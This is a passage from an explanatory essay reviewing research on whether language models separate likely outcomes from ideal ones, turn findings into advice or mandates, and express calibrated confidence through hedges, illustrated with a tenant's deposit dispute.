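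The evidence from real topics in the 2024 version is much weaker. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a first number for 36 everyday quantities, and for 24 of them the first number fell on the same side of the average as the ideal. But many of the first numbers were close to 3 whatever the topic. For daily calories, the mean first number was 3.7, which counts as drift towards the ideal of 2,000 because it is below the average of 2,400. A model that answered "3" to everything would therefore also appear to drift towards the ideal on topics where the ideal is below the average.

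The 2025 version covers 500 concepts and 15 models. According to the researchers' own summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the pull towards the ideal appeared throughout and was stronger in larger models and in those with more training to follow instructions. When GPT-4 acted as a doctor, it tended to recommend recovery times shorter than the average, in line with the shorter times it gave as ideal. The summary treats this as a danger to patients. It could be, but a recommendation is supposed to reflect some view of what is best. The figures would clearly be wrong as a forecast of when hospital beds will become free.

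Odd single answers also have a rival explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions can state how a quantity is distributed, but the answers they give one at a time don't follow that distribution. It attributes the failure to the instruction training, not to any ideal. This could explain the row of threes but not why glubbing times moved with the grades, so the ideal probably still has some influence.

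### Aligned models as predictors of people

Chatbots go through alignment training, which might make them worse at predicting what people do. The training rewards responses that people approve of, but people often do things that others wouldn't approve of, such as bluffing, holding grudges and turning down fair offers. A model trained on approval might therefore predict that people will behave better than they do.

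Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. The researchers took records of games that people had really played, stopped each one where a person had to decide, and gave the model everything up to that point. They then read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible next words. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, the prediction was

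*p*(accept) = *P*("accept") / (*P*("accept") + *P*("reject"))

They correlated these predictions with what people did and counted which model in each pair came closer. They left out a comparison if either model put little probability on the permitted words or neither predicted people's behavior even moderately well.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|
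| Bargaining over how to split a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, where a buyer decides whether to trust a seller | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Two simple games of cooperation and coordination, repeated for ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The base models won by almost ten to one. They still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so the format of the prompts does not explain their lead. In bargaining, the gap was wider among larger models.

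Explicitly telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help. The base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 in that variant. A clear question was enough in the glubbing experiment, probably because the average of a hundred listed numbers is easier to check against the prompt than a stranger's reaction to a third low offer.

The aligned models did better than the base models in simpler situations. In the first round, before the players had any history with each other, the aligned models won in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The aligned models also won 57 to 14 on single-round games and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. If alignment simply removed knowledge of how people behave, the aligned models should have lost in these simpler situations too.

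Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely people follow game theory. In single-round games, human choices had a correlation of 0.62 (where 1 is a perfect match) with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The aligned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Predicting equilibrium play therefore works when people follow the theory, but fails once they start to punish and reward each other for earlier moves.

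Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a similar success for a newer aligned model in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life in each pair they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. These were one-off choices, where Shapira and colleagues would expect an aligned model to do well.

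The mathematics of alignment training suggests how the bias could arise. In a common form of the training, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / *β*)

where *r* is the reward for a response and *β* controls how close the model must stay to its base version. Take an invented case in which a base model gives "accept" a probability of 40% and "reject" 60%. If reviewers prefer agreement, so that "accept" earns a reward of 1 and "reject" earns 0, and *β* is 0.5, the weights become 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96 and 0.6. The new probability of "accept" is 2.96 / 3.56, or about 83%. Nothing about human bargainers has changed, but the model's forecast of them has more than doubled. The formula describes the responses that training rewards, so the explanation also assumes that the same shift carries over to predictions about other people.

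The word "normative" in the paper's title covers two standards that can conflict: what reviewers approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, and the Nash equilibrium, which in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other. The measurements show that aligned models are closer to the equilibrium in single-round games and worse at predicting people in longer ones. They do not directly show that the models predict what reviewers would approve of.

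The study also covers only models that anyone can download, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their main products. The people in the games played against language models, but the researchers either hadn't told them this or had said only that the opponent might be artificial.

If the finding extends to commercial chatbots, it particularly affects the tenant's forecast. Before anyone has written a letter, "the landlord will probably pay" is a prediction about a first move, and an aligned model may make it quite well. Once the landlord has ignored two letters and the tenant has left an angry review, the dispute is more like the later rounds of a bargaining game. A chatbot is then more likely to predict what a reasonable landlord would do than what this landlord will do.

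### Confusing one kind of good with another

Moral judgements can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with how people behave. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish three kinds of "good": morally good, grammatically correct and worth a lot of money. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an act and the number of grammatical errors varied independently, and asked people and models to rate each sentence for both.

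People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2 9B. On a scale from −10 to +10, for example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

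The models showed the same confusion when rating prices. In a second set of sentences, an object such as a watch appeared in the background of a good or bad deed, and the models rated the object's value. When Qwen2.5 7B rated objects alone, its scores correlated with their retail prices at 0.78. When the objects appeared in the sentences, the correlation fell to 0.24, and the scores followed the morality of the deed instead. Cho and colleagues then removed the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to morality, and its price ratings became more accurate. This is good evidence that moral content was interfering with the ratings, and that the model had not just lost track of the object.

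The error ran in only one direction, since moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept morality, grammar and price apart in their ratings, and Mistral-Small 24B confused only morality and price. Most of the models that made the error were small or old, so newer chatbots may rarely make it.

Alignment can't be the only cause, because Cho and colleagues found the same overlap in base models, before any training to follow instructions. They suspect that ordinary language contributes because it uses "good" for all three, much as the ambiguity of "should" makes that word hard to read. In the tenant's case, a chatbot would make a comparable mistake if it estimated a higher payout because the landlord had behaved badly, when the rules award only the actual cost of the repairs.

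### A test that could settle the question

Together these results suggest that many models can separate what is likely from what is right when the question is explicit and the facts are simple. They seem to do so less reliably when the wording is loose or the answer depends on a history of dealings between people. However, no single study checks both a model's predictions against real outcomes and its advice. The benchmark has no real outcomes, and the games include no requests for advice.

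A better test would use real deposit disputes that ended after the models' training data did. The researchers would then know how each dispute turned out, and the models could not have read the result. Each model would give the probability that the landlord pays and, separately, advice on whether to write a letter. The researchers would change one detail at a time and compare the answers:

| Change to the case | Probability that the landlord pays | Advice about writing |
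|---|---|---|
| Similar landlords paid in 30% of past disputes instead of 70%. | Falls | May change |
| The tenant now needs a good reference more than the money. | Stays the same | May change |
| The tenant urgently needs the money, and the landlord doesn't know. | Stays the same | May change |
| The tenant asks "What happens with my deposit now?" instead of "Will the landlord pay?" | Stays the same | Stays the same |

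The third change matters most because it makes payment more desirable without making it more likely, much as the grades did for glubbing. If a model's forecast rises with the tenant's need, the model is mixing what is desirable with what is likely.

The test would also have to avoid the benchmark's problems. Models should be able to answer that they don't have enough information, and the researchers should count those answers separately so that caution isn't mistaken for leakage. The researchers should also vary the order of the options, include disputes with several rounds of letters, and compare base and aligned versions of a model wherever both exist.

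If a model's forecasts matched the outcomes and didn't change with the tenant's needs, however the question was worded, its answers would already separate what is likely from what should be done, and labels would only have to show the difference. If the forecasts met that standard only when the tenant explicitly asked "Will the landlord pay?", a service could ask the model separately what is likely and what should be done, before it writes its reply, and label each part. If urgent need raised the forecast even under the explicit question, the label "prediction" would be applied to a forecast biased by the tenant's need, and the developer would have to fix the forecasts before labelling them.

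## Whether models turn findings into advice and advice into obligation

A model that forecasts and advises soundly can still change the kind of a statement when it rewrites someone else's text. Suppose the tenant pastes in a charity's report and asks for the main point. The report states that 62% of the tenants surveyed who wrote to their landlord got their deposit back without a dispute (an invented figure). The chatbot could output any of these:

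1. "In the survey, 62% of tenants who wrote to their landlord got their deposit back without a dispute."
2. "Writing to the landlord gets deposits back."
3. "Tenants should write to the landlord first."
4. "Tenants must write to the landlord before they open a dispute."

Only the first is faithful to the survey. The second is still a description, but it covers tenants the charity never asked. The third is a recommendation and needs a premise about what tenants want. The fourth is a mandate, and the survey contains no rule to support it. Researchers have good measurements of how often models broaden a finding, some older figures on how often they turn a finding into advice, and very little data on how often they turn advice into a requirement.

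### From findings to advice

The largest study of the first two changes is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading journals, half of them medical and half covering science in general. Coders checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

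- **Generic:** a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective", where a narrower claim would be about the people in the study.
- **Present tense:** "coffee does not increase" extra heartbeats, where a narrower claim would be that it did not do so in the trial.
- **Action guiding:** "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients", where a narrower claim would be that these patients benefit from CBT, a talking therapy.

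The models' summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. The gap was wider for full articles, where Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the experts who summarise new research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the experts' summaries, which were not significantly broader than the articles.

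An odds ratio sounds larger than the underlying difference in rates. If 20% of expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to a rate of about 55%. The models' rate would then be less than three times the experts', which is still a large difference.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, with odds 1.9 times those under a plain request for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this resembles the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they did not test the idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, overgeneralising in 8% of summaries under the accuracy prompt and 14% under the plain one.

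None of these headline figures separates advice from the other two kinds of broadening. For the four older models, which they selected in January 2024, Peters and Chin-Yee also give a breakdown. These are the numbers of summaries, out of 200 per model, in which each change occurred under the plain prompt:

| Change from abstract to summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
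| Specific claim becomes generic | 31 | 51 | 53 | 13 |
| Generic claim becomes specific | 13 | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| Past tense becomes present | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
| Present tense becomes past | 9 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Description becomes advice | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Advice becomes description | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The models turned a description into advice in 19 of 800 summaries, or 2.4%, and advice into a description in 30. Most of the broadening came from dropping quantities and changing tenses, and a past-tense description put into the present tense is still a description. On these figures, the older models were somewhat more likely to lose a recommendation than to invent one. Losing one matters too, because a patient who reads only the summary won't know that the researchers advised anything.

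The accuracy prompt may have made the two GPT models more likely to add advice than to remove it. With the prompt, shifts to advice rose from 8 to 17 in 400 summaries, while shifts away from advice rose only from 11 to 13. These counts are small, but a user who asks for special care may get slightly more unrequested advice.

Peters and Chin-Yee report only totals for the six newer models, which they tested on the medical abstracts in March 2025. Under the plain prompt, overgeneralisations ranged from 14% of summaries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71% for Llama 3.3 70B. These totals don't show whether invented advice became more common, because a summary counts as an overgeneralisation if it has a broad conclusion of any kind and the original has none. Generic claims are by definition in the present tense, and most advice is too, so nearly every summary that counts has also shifted from past to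 present tense. In all eight combinations of older model and prompt that the breakdown covers, the total exactly equals the number of these tense shifts. The 71% therefore probably reflects how often Llama 3.3 wrote "is" where the abstract had "was". The researchers have published their coding, so anyone could work out the figure for advice.

Some of the changes coded as advice are also debatable. In one of the three examples that Peters and Chin-Yee picked at random, the abstract was already close to advice. It ended by "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "should be considered" in its summary. In another, surgeons found that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". DeepSeek's wording doesn't recommend the procedure outright, but it is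 a mixed case like "The boiler is safe".

Peters and Chin-Yee object to models adding advice that a study didn't give, because the researchers may have made no recommendation for lack of evidence. Even when the evidence is excellent, advice needs a premise about what patients want.

Broad descriptions may also lead readers to infer advice. "Writing to the landlord gets deposits back" doesn't recommend anything, but it seems to apply to the tenant reading it in a way that a survey result doesn't, and most tenants who want their deposit back would conclude that they should write. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople judged generic claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A model that treats generic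 claims as this strong is likely to be bad at detecting when it has used one in place of a narrower claim.

### From events to feelings

A model can also replace a description with another that has much weaker support. Suppose the tenant's file shows that the landlord has not answered two letters. The file supports "The landlord hasn't replied", but "The landlord is refusing to pay" is a guess about the landlord's intentions, since the landlord may be in hospital and unable to reply.

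Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, studied this kind of step in a more serious setting. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires about their experiences over the past month. Ten models that run on a researcher's own computers then predicted the questionnaire scores from that month's messages.

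Three of the questionnaires asked about things that can happen in the messages themselves, such as insults, discriminatory remarks and conversations about mental health. For these, the best-performing method's scores correlated with the participants' own at 0.27 to 0.38. The other five depended more on how participants saw their lives, such as whether they felt they belonged or whether social media interfered with their sleep. Here the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.05, so the models essentially could not predict which participants would score higher than others.

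The models' written reasoning shows how some of the errors arose. In one case, friends had listened, replied kindly and offered practical help. The model treated this as direct evidence of support and predicted a score of 3.8, but the participant's own score was 0. In another, a model predicted the maximum score of 7 for belonging because of affectionate emojis and frequent chats, but the participant's answers came to 2. Messages in which a friend offers help don't show whether the help was enough. Ding and colleagues note that many offers of help may even be a sign of greater need.

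Missing evidence caused similar mistakes. One model looked for messages that linked social media to anxiety or withdrawal, found none, and gave a score of 0 to a participant whose actual score was 3.33. Teenagers don't necessarily report such things to their friends. Jülich's third status, "Undetermined", is meant to prevent this error.

These cases show how the models went wrong but not how often, because Ding and colleagues chose half of the 204 pieces of reasoning they analysed from predictions with large errors. The task also required a score every time, just as the hiring questions in the benchmark on likely and right outcomes required models to select a candidate. Some models noted that the evidence was missing but still gave a number. A chatbot allowed to reply "I can't tell from these messages" might do better.

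Ding and colleagues propose that systems report separately what they observed, what they inferred and what they could not establish. For the first participant, a system would report that friends had offered help in several conversations, that the participant might have felt supported, and that the messages don't show whether the participant did. They have not yet tested this proposal. Separate reporting would catch an inference presented as an observation, which labels for claim type would miss because "friends offered help" and "the participant felt supported" are both descriptions.

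### From someone's claim to plain fact

Answers about news are another test, because much of the news reports what people have said. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and its journalists then rated the answers on five criteria, including "Is the response clear about what is someone's opinion and what is fact?"

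Of the 2,709 answers rated, 45% had at least one significant problem. The most common causes were sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Confusing opinion with fact was a less common cause, affecting at most 14% of answers. But answers did badly on questions that depended on separating opinion from fact. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Orbán question is hard partly because calling someone a dictator both describes and condemns them.

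The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives examples of an assistant presenting opinions or disputed claims as fact. When asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". It was stating as its own an opinion from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. When asked how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

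In both cases the assistant dropped what Prince and colleagues would call an attribution shield, a phrase such as "according to the White House". Without that phrase, a true description of what someone had claimed became a disputed description of tariffs. The Toolkit classes this as failing to signpost an opinion, but the White House's account of its own arithmetic is either right or wrong, so it is not an opinion in the usual sense. The criterion therefore seems to measure whether assistants keep track of who made a claim more than whether they separate kinds of claim.

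Advice comes up mainly under another criterion, which the broadcasters call editorialisation. When asked whether climate change was getting better, Gemini answered that "it is crucial to limit the rise in global temperatures" and attributed this to the German broadcaster ARD in general, without linking to a particular report. The user had asked for a description and got a recommendation as well. Gemini also said that slowing climate change requires cutting emissions to zero rapidly. The evaluator objected to both sentences, but the second has the conditional form that Betz recommends to scientific advisers.

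The Toolkit contains one clear case of an invented obligation. Czech Radio asked Perplexity whether surrogacy is legal in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it, and Perplexity presented it as completely banned. This is a false reported mandate, and a couple who believed it might give up on surrogacy even though no law forbids it. The Toolkit classes the mistake as one of "scope or generalization", alongside an answer that gave the UK's number of bird flu cases as the figure for the UK and Europe. Because the study has no separate category for errors about rules, it can't show how often assistants make rules up.

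There is also reason for some caution about the failure rates. The journalists were judging how companies had used work by the journalists' own employers, and the broadcasters are campaigning for more control over that use. The assistants have also changed since then, and they were already improving. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in its first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

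### From "should" to "must"

The surrogacy answer shows that a model can state a rule where none exists. Whether models generally overstate what is required is a different matter, and the most extensive evidence comes from counting words. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should" in texts by people and by models. In the fiction and the school essays, for example, models responded to the same prompts as the human writers. The rates are per 10,000 words:

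| Kind of text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on *New York Times* articles | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Answers to questions on medicine, law, finance and other topics | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Short fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 (GPT-4o), 9.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |
| Replies to requests for personal advice | 47.9 | 13.0 to 23.1 |
| Verdicts on whether someone behaved badly | 51.0 | 11.9 to 33.5 |

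The last two rows are the most relevant here because they come from eleven models that were giving advice or passing judgement. All eleven used these words much less often than people did. In the advice data, GPT-5 used them 17.1 times per 10,000 words. Gemini had the highest rate of the models, at 23.1, which is still less than half the human rate.

The models' lower rate of these words may make less difference to readers than it seems, because the models also wrote much longer answers. The human replies that Hart and colleagues analysed averaged about 124 words and the models' about 345. Multiplying length by rate gives roughly 0.6 of these words per reply for both, though the models' replies have more text around them. If anything, this comparison understates the models' share, because Hart and colleagues left out human replies shorter than 50 words, which were almost half the total.

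The advice data doesn't separate "should" from "must". For that we have to turn to the narratives and the answers to questions, for which Hart and colleagues give average rates for each phrase. The shares in this table are my calculation from those rates:

| Phrase | People, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | Share of people's total | Share of models' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 | 29% | 29% |
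| have to, has to, had to | 8.2 | 2.5 | 39% | 16% |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 | 21% | 34% |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 | 12% | 22% |

"Should" has the same share in models' writing as in people's, whereas we would expect "must" to replace some uses of it if models were turning advice into obligation. Models do choose differently among the words for necessity, preferring "need to" and "must" where people write "have to". A chatbot may therefore be more likely than a housing adviser to write "You must upload your tenancy agreement", but only because the adviser would have written "You have to".

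The same pattern appears in prohibitions. People wrote "can't" 4.9 times per 10,000 words and models 0.9 times, while models wrote the more formal "cannot" slightly more often (1.2 against 0.7).

Even the preference for "must" depends on the kind of text. In Hart and colleagues' fiction results, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both used "must" less than human storytellers did, which contradicts the paper's description of the preference as stable across genres. "Need to" varies even more. ChatGPT used it more than people did when answering questions (8.7 against 6.4), but in the school essays GPT-4o used it 0.3 times per 10,000 words and the students 7.7 times.

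Hart and colleagues think the models picked up these habits from formal writing, which makes up much of their training data. "Need to" is common in instructions, and "have to" in conversation. This explanation fits the contrast between "can't" and "cannot" well, but it fits less well with a test the researchers ran. If models follow published prose, they should come closest to human rates for the phrases that have become more common in books since 1960. Among the seven phrases for obligation, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction (−0.31). Alignment training may also play a part, since it could discourage models from telling people what to do. Developers have a practical reason to find out which explanation is right, because they can change how they train a model on feedback more easily than the written record it learns from.

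### Counting words and counting requirements

Models can use fewer obligation words without requiring or advising less. As Hart and colleagues acknowledge, the counts don't distinguish between different uses of a word. "The landlord should return it within 30 days" adds one to the total whichever of its three readings is meant. "Had to" usually reports a past obligation, so a story that uses it often may place no demands on anyone.

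The list also misses many ways of advising and requiring. "Write to the landlord today" and "It is worth writing to the landlord" are both advice, and "The service requires your tenancy agreement" is a mandate, but none of them would be counted. A chatbot that answered every question with a list of orders could have the lowest score in the study, because an order doesn't need a modal verb. To find out whether models demand less than people, someone would have to read a sample of the sentences, including those that contain none of the seven phrases, and classify them by function.

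Counts from separate texts also can't show a particular piece of advice turning into a rule. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same statement through a rewrite, as Peters and Chin-Yee did. Clinical guidelines and internet standards would be good material because they define how strong each statement is. If a guideline has "we suggest" and the summary has "doctors must", or if a standard's SHOULD becomes "is required to", the model has changed a recommendation into a mandate. The summaries would be harder to judge than the originals, because "should" in ordinary English covers both weak and strong advice. A model that replaced "we suggest" with "patients should" might have kept the panel's meaning or strengthened it.

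## Whether hedges in model outputs reflect the model's confidence

A model can make clear whether a statement is a description or advice and still misstate how well supported it is. Writers show the level of support with hedges, so the view that careful wording is enough depends on hedges being informative. If a chatbot writes "The landlord has probably missed the deadline", the word "probably" helps the tenant only if answers with "probably" are right less often than unhedged answers and more often than answers with "possibly".

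### Measuring what a marker is worth

Researchers can test this with questions that have known answers. They sort a model's answers by the epistemic marker in each one, work out how often the answers with each marker are right, and then check whether that share holds on other questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this share the marker's confidence:

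confidence of "probably" = right answers with "probably" / all answers with "probably"

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot answers 200 questions about deposits, then some new questions about deposits, and finally some about parking fines:

| Marker | Right on the first deposit questions | Right on new deposit questions | Right on parking fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly" | 45 of 50 (90%) | 88% | 70% |
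| "probably" | 75 of 100 (75%) | 73% | 50% |
| "possibly" | 30 of 50 (60%) | 62% | 55% |

On the new deposit questions, the original figures are off by 2 percentage points for each marker. On parking fines, they are off by 20, 25 and 5 points, or about 17 on average, and answers marked "possibly" are now better than those marked "probably". Someone who had learned from the deposit questions how far to trust each of this chatbot's hedges would misjudge its answers about fines.

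A set of markers is useful only if each marker's accuracy is stable across topics and differs from that of the others. If answers using each of the three words were right 75% of the time on every topic, the figures would be stable, but the tenant would learn nothing from the choice of word.

The test is lenient in one respect, because a model can pass without using hedges in their ordinary sense. A model whose answers containing "possibly" were consistently right 95% of the time would pass, although no tenant would understand the word that way.

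### Stability within and across datasets

Liu and colleagues ran the test on seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used seven sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and arithmetic, and prompted the models to include markers. A marker's accuracy on earlier questions predicted its accuracy on new questions from the same set with an average error of 8.2 points. When the new questions came from a different set, the average error was 17.7 points. Asking the models for a percentage instead gave an average error of 16.6 points, so the markers had a clear advantage only on questions from the same set. Even on those questions, GPT-4o's percentages were slightly better than its markers, with an error of 7.6 points against 8.6.

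The ranking of the markers was also inconsistent across question sets, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A marker's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the set, with an average correlation of 0.76. How often answers marked "probably" were correct therefore depended heavily on how hard the questions were, which a tenant cannot judge.

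More accurate models had steadier markers, and Liu and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models understand the markers better. High accuracy alone could also explain the steadiness, because if a model is right 90% of the time on every set, its markers have little room to vary. GPT-4o's markers varied least across sets, but they also differed least from one another within a set.

A model might still use its markers to report something real about itself, even if that doesn't match its accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times:

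internal confidence = 1 − (answers that contradict the sentence / all the extra answers)

If a chatbot writes that the landlord has 30 days, and two of ten further answers contradict this, Liu and Cohan put its internal confidence at 80%. They averaged these scores over all the sentences with a given marker. Like Vardi and Sedoc's certificates, the method measures consistency, not accuracy.

The results resemble those of the earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 1, a marker's average differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets.

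The two studies seem to disagree about ranking. Liu and Cohan found that most models kept their markers in much the same order across datasets, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But they had counted the absence of any hedge as a marker, and unhedged sentences reliably came near the top. They repeated the analysis without these sentences and give the results for five models:

| Model | Ranking correlation, all sentences | Ranking correlation, hedged sentences only |
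|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

With one exception, the correlations fall to about those of the better models in the 2025 study. A tenant can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged at all, but much less from whether it used "probably" or "possibly".

Newer models are not clearly better at this. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the error across datasets fell from 0.22 to 0.13, but the relative spread between markers also fell, from 0.22 to 0.08. The newer model's hedges are more consistent across datasets but less useful for judging which answers to trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a spread of 0.08, and its ranking correlation of 0.32 was the lowest of all 13 models.

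### Hedges as readers understand them

Readers don't know how often a particular model is right when it says "probably", so they give the word its ordinary meaning. A stricter test therefore compares how confident an answer sounds to people with how often such answers are right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate the confidence of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that scores any hedged sentence, then used it to score models' answers to factual questions.

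Their main measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, if we pick one of each at random. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. These are some of the results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

| Model | Hedges under a plain prompt | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
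| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Under a plain prompt, GPT-5's wording did not separate right answers from wrong ones, and telling it to hedge hardly helped. The confidence percentages it gave did much better, so the model had information about its reliability that its wording left out. With Claude Sonnet 4, one added instruction made the hedges quite informative and cut the average gap between how sure it sounded and how often it was right from 54 points to 20, but its percentages were uninformative.

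Some of the improvement may come from refusals, since Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when calculating AUROC. A model that declines the questions it would have got wrong scores well on this measure even if its other hedges are poor. Declining those questions is useful, but it doesn't show whether words such as "probably" reflect the model's confidence.

Terranova and colleagues, whose seven-language survey of how people read hedges came up earlier, also compared those readings with the models' own confidence. They tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language, and measured confidence in four ways:

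- the probability the model gave to the option it chose;
- how often it chose the same option in ten attempts;
- a percentage it stated;
- a hedge it wrote, converted to a range of probabilities based on native speakers' readings.

The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, generally followed by repeated attempts, then hedges, then stated percentages. Asking for a hedge also seemed to make the internal probabilities less accurate. Their average error was 0.11 when the model just answered and 0.28 when it had to hedge after seeing five examples. Some stated percentages were below 25% on questions with four options, which makes no sense because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

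The ranking partly reversed when Terranova and colleagues removed the options and let some of the models answer freely. The average probability of the words in an answer then had an error of 0.54, probably because it reflects fluency more than truth. Hedges had a slightly lower error of 0.49, which is a typical gap of about 49 percentage points between how sure an answer sounded and how often such answers were right.

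The models were better calibrated in English than in the other six languages, though the difference from French was not significant. English kept its lead after the researchers adjusted for the models' greater accuracy in it. Someone who asks in Japanese about a deposit may therefore get less reliable facts and less reliable hints about which ones to doubt.

These studies differ on whether hedges or percentages are the better guide. Terranova and colleagues found hedges better, Tao and colleagues found that it depends on the model, and Liu and colleagues found percentages slightly better once the subject changed. None of the results supports taking a hedge at face value, and because the models and the methods of scoring hedges differ a lot between the studies, a developer would have to test the particular chatbot.

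### Hedges nobody asked for

Most of these experiments told the model to hedge, which few tenants would think to do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied hedges that five open models produced without being told to. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a crucial detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led was also asked with "this chief" in place of his name.

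Models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, a difference too small to be much use in telling the two apart. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. Using hedges to identify wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.56.

Removing the detail should have made the models much less sure. In about a third of cases they asked for the missing information, which is the best response. When they answered anyway, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged wrong answers about as often as before. They mentioned the missing context or stated which chief they had assumed in only 6% of these answers. A tenant who asks "How long does the landlord have?" without naming a country could likewise get a confident figure from the wrong country's law.

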